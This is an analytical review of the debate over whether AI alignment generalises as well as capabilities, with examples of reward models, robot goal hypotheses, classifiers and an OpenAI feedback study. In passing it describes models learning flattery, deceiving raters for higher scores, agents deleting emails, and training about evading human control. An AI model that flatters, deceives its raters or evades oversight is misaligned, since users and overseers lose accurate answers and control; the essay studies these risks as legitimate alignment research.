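A recent defence of the claim, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, from the AI company Goodfire, accepts that training can leave capabilities flawed. In its example, a model's training data happens to contain many logarithm problems whose answers begin with the digit 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms, but also to expect answers to begin with 2. When it later uses a wrong answer in code, the code fails or works badly, and the model looks for the error and recalculates.

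Suppose flawed data taught the model to value seeming nice and making people depend on it when it can. If the model noticed this desire, it would judge the desire by its current desires, which might not give it any reason to change. The post compares this with people, who try to calm their nerves before an exam but don't try to make their desire for sex serve reproduction again.

This argument requires only that later experience can repair capabilities, not that training gets them right the first time. But in the example, the model overrides its habit on just one problem, and the habit stays in its parameters unless someone trains the model further. The repair also depends on the model getting a result that it can recognise as wrong, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't get when it labels a cat as an elephant.

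How often learners have an external check on their answers depends on the subject. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* points out that a chess program can practise against itself because it has a built-in rule for checkmate, and that proof-checking software can play the same role in mathematics. Macroeconomics, military strategy and running a business have no such check. People made progress in mathematics long before proof checkers by using what the review calls discernment, a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment can improve with practice, but nothing outside the learner guarantees that it will. Correction is therefore quick and reliable for some capabilities but slow and partial for others, which makes the contrast with goals look more like one of degree.

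### When the intended goal scores worse

These writers also describe how training may favour an unintended goal over the intended one, a problem that is easy to confuse with underdetermination. Yudkowsky notes that human raters make systematic errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. The Goodfire post argues that the intended goal may not get the best score in training. A model with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether it should be solving so many maths problems, and score worse than a model with a stranger goal that simply solves them.

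Suppose raters score each answer by its helpfulness *h* plus 0.3 times its flattery *f*. If *h* and *f* vary independently, a model that learns the weights from enough ratings will arrive at 1 and 0.3, and more ratings won't change them. The ratings then fully determine the goal, but it is the wrong goal because it includes flattery. If every answer were exactly as flattering as it is helpful, so that *h* = *f*, any two weights that add up to 1.3 would fit the ratings, and the goal would be underdetermined.

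More varied examples solve the second problem but not the first. Evidence that raters reward flattery therefore isn't evidence that training leaves goals underdetermined. A model can also learn false beliefs from bad data, as in the logarithm example, but we can check a logarithm without going back to that data.

### Whether feedback corrects goals as well

Developers also train models on data about what people prefer, so training also penalises behaviour that people dislike. In the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022), Ramana Kumar's list of arguments on both sides, one argument is that this makes people's feedback as powerful as the world's. A commenter objects that the loss function, the score that training is designed to reduce, corrects the model but doesn't capture what people want. For example, a model can get a better rating by deceiving the rater. Another commenter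 argues that developers who try to repair a bad feedback signal depend on their own ability to notice problems, which is also unreliable, whereas almost any feedback on a difficult task will select for capabilities.

One reply is that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. If so, feedback may exclude the worst goals without determining exactly the right one. This seems plausible where people can see and understand the outcome, but it doesn't answer the objection about deception, which concerns outcomes they can't.

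*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence from OpenAI on how far such feedback carries over to new situations. The experiments used artificial conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. The researchers spent 5% of one model's reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on standard data, and trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, the artificial conversations were all about health, and the model improved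 on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

These results count against Soares's view that nothing pulls different systems towards the same good aims, since feedback in one area evidently changed behaviour in others. But the pull seems weak. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between two alignment tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. They also cite findings that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, so the shared structure can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

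The tests also measure behaviour, so a better score doesn't show a model's reasons for behaving well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses "inner alignment" for the aim of having models behave well "for the right reasons", so that we can trust them where we can't check. The OpenAI experiments can't show whether goals or capabilities generalise farther, because they don't measure how far a similar amount of training in one skill would spread to other skills.

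Good behaviour in one setting doesn't always carry over to another. According to *May research note*, on the values of language models, developers often train chatbots to hold back when unsure whether a response is safe, but the same models may take risky actions when working as agents, such as permanently deleting emails. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training on more kinds of decision in more contexts, including whether to evade human control. It warns that this training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a system that reasons well.

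### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues for the reverse asymmetry, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. In the usual training from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is often a small layer on top of a large language model, which suggests that human values are easy to extract from what the large model has already learned.

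He also appeals to a general pattern in computing, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults find it easier to criticise outcomes than to achieve them. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging than when acting, because a cautious system can judge anything unfamiliar to be bad, while a system that has to act can't avoid uncertainty so simply.

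Most of this evidence compares two capabilities. If a capability is what a system can do, telling good outcomes from bad ones is a capability, and it may well generalise farther than the ability to bring about good ones. Even if it does, the system may not aim at the outcomes it can recognise as good. Soares illustrates this with chimpanzees, which learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. This gives us little reason to expect that a more intelligent chimpanzee would give up its hunger drive once it understood evolution.

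The connection between a system's judgement and its goals depends on how the system works. In an agent that plans by predicting outcomes and rating them, the part that rates outcomes sets the goal, so improving its judgement would improve the goal. Millidge calls it trivial to get such an agent to plan for a given goal, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in agents that partly act without such planning. He also acknowledges that a model trained against a reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly. His argument is therefore strongest for agents with a separate part for rating outcomes, if that part stays accurate when the agent searches for highly rated outcomes.

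### Two sets of hypotheses

We can think of a learner as starting with two sets of hypotheses, one about how the world works and one about what to pursue, though none of these writers describes the dispute quite this way. Training data rule out some hypotheses in each set but may leave several.

Suppose a robot learns in a building with ten doors, each either locked or unlocked. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and each door the robot tries halves the number that remain, so after trying all ten it knows which are locked. The robot has also earned reward for reaching a yellow line. This fits at least four goals: reach yellow things, reach lines, reach yellow lines, or reach any object. Trying doors doesn't help the robot choose between these goals, and neither does looking at red lines and yellow gems. But if it earns reward at a red line and none at a yellow gem, "reach lines"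 is the only one of the four that still fits.

In probability notation, let w be a hypothesis about the world and g a hypothesis about the goal. If the robot can see the whole state of the building and its initial beliefs about w and g are independent, then

P(w, g | data) ∝ [P(w) · ∏ P(s′ | s, a, w)] × [P(g) · ∏ P(r | s, g)]

Here s is a state, a is the action taken there, s′ is the state that follows, r is the reward, and ∏ is the product over everything the robot has seen. Because w appears only in the first bracket and g only in the second, different kinds of data correct the two sets. Observing what actions do shrinks only the first set, and only feedback on outcomes shrinks the second.

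But it doesn't follow that training leaves more goals open than hypotheses about the world. A robot that has tried no doors still has 1,024 possible buildings to consider but only four possible goals, and two well-chosen rewards would be enough to identify the goal. The two kinds of underdetermination differ in where the correction comes from, but how much remains open depends on how much data of each type the learner gets and how varied that data is.

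This may be part of why the two sides disagree. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI will work autonomously. A supervised system gets both kinds of data, but a system that learns alone for a long time mostly gets observations. Its knowledge of the world can therefore keep improving while any errors in its goal remain.

The separation also depends on the two sets being independent, but in practice observation can make a goal easier to learn. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values. Without noise, finding all the weights takes 10,000 suitably varied ratings. If the learner has already learned from observation to summarise each picture by 20 features, and the reward depends only on those, 20 ratings are enough. Millidge makes a similar point about small reward models. Observation makes some goals much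 simpler to express, but the learner still needs feedback to choose among them. The same 20 features might describe both what people want and what they will approve of, so the feedback has to include cases where these differ.

Learning what people want doesn't settle the system's goal either, because people's wants are facts about the world. When a system learns about human values by reading a lot about them, the first set shrinks, but the second shrinks only if something makes the system pursue what it has learned.

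### Classifiers and agents without a world model

An ordinary image classifier learns only from labelled pictures, so both its ability to recognise cats and its aim of naming the cat rather than the texture must come from them. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more* imagines a function that correctly labels every 96 × 96 pixel greyscale picture, using 0 to 9 for digits and X for everything else. The commenter says this function captures what one would want from a digit classifier. With 256 shades of grey, there are roughly 10²²,¹⁹⁴ such pictures, and a training set covers a tiny share of them. If a trained classifier departs from the function on the rest, we could say either that it failed to learn what digits look like or that it learned to label something slightly different. Because the classifier learns only from labelled pictures, it had no other data that could have corrected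 one of these faults and not the other.

So the argument from two kinds of data doesn't apply to texture bias in a classifier trained only on labels. It applies a little better to a network that first learns from unlabelled pictures and then gets a small labelling layer. In that case, the pictures largely determine which features the network has, and the labels determine which it uses.

An agent can also learn without a model of the world. In one simple kind of reinforcement learning, the agent plays a game, and training makes its actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If the reward is always zero, training changes nothing, even if the agent has opened many doors. Like the classifier, such an agent can't correct its errors through observation alone. It learns its skills and its goal from the same rewards and stores them together as a tendency to act in certain ways.

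Capabilities and goals may still differ in how underdetermined they are. Suppose an agent trains on 100 games with the same number of rewards in each. Every game requires dodging obstacles, but each has its own target. Dodging gets 100 times as much feedback as any single target. If errors fall with the square root of the amount of feedback, as they do for a simple average, the error in dodging will be about a tenth as large as the error in any one target. This would be a modest version of Soares's claim that many tasks teach the same lessons. But if every game comes with a written instruction, then following the instruction, which is a goal rather than a skill, is also useful in all 100 games.

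Training on rewards also corrects only the skills that affect reward. When the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level, an agent could earn full reward by running to the right, so it lost no reward if it couldn't find a coin elsewhere. Training a model to predict everything it sees would constrain its skills more, because any bad prediction would lower its score, whether or not the prediction mattered for a goal.

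Language models fall between these cases. They first learn to predict text, which is a form of observation, and later learn from feedback. But the data that teach a model about people can also give it tendencies to act like them, so the two brackets in the formula are no longer clearly separate. In the same discussion of Kumar's list, a commenter suggests that a model might lie simply because it predicts that a person would lie in that situation.

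### What the definitions imply

The answer also depends on which definitions we use. The papers containing these definitions don't cover this, but we can work it out by comparing two models that fit the training data equally well and behave differently on new inputs.

| Definition | How it describes the difference between the models | How goals and capabilities compare |
|---|---|---|
| A capability is success as tested | They can do different things | No separate goals to compare |
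| A goal is the behavioural objective, assuming optimal behaviour | They aim at different things | No capability failures to compare |
| A capability is what quick tuning brings out, and a goal needs no tuning | It depends on how much tuning we allow | A difference of degree |
| A goal is an internal representation that guides planning | They predict differently, rate outcomes differently, or both | Possibly a difference in kind |

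The first two definitions put every difference on one side of the boundary, so we can't use them to compare capabilities with goals. Under the tuning definition, the two differ only in how much tuning we allow, so the difference is one of degree. As noted earlier, this definition also implies, before we look at any data, that capabilities vary less than goals between similar models.

A definition based on internal goals allows a difference in kind between capabilities and goals, but doesn't guarantee one. An agent might have one part that predicts and another that rates, with both trained only by reward. An engineer could tell that agent's bad predictions from its bad ratings, but would have to correct both with the same kind of data. A difference in kind requires both separate parts and separate sources of correction. For example, the predicting part might learn from everything the agent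 sees, while the rating part learns only from rewards.

### If capabilities are underdetermined too

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that networks that do equally well in training can compute their answers in essentially different ways. The argument isn't specific to goals, and shortcuts such as the pneumonia network's are good evidence that the same problem affects capabilities.

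Shortcuts are still consistent with the claim that correcting a capability takes different data from correcting a goal. Suppose a medical system predicts how patients will fare and then learns what happened to them. If it had relied on which hospital a scan came from, its predictions would go wrong at a new hospital, and it could learn from these errors without anyone telling it what to aim for. But the patients' outcomes would not determine whether it should aim for their recovery or for lower hospital costs. The pneumonia classifier would have needed diagnoses as well as new scans to correct its shortcut, because the scans alone would not have revealed its errors.

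A learner may not use the right data even when they are available. Hermann and Lampinen's network, for example, relied on the easier but less reliable cue in strings of digits. So the existence of a correction doesn't mean that it will work.

The evidence from shortcuts is therefore compatible with a difference in kind, but only a narrower one than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The narrower claim is that a system that keeps learning from observation has a way to correct its beliefs that doesn't also correct its goals. To conclude that capabilities generalise farther than goals, we would also have to show that these corrections happen often and extend to the skills that matter, and that people's feedback doesn't correct goals as quickly.
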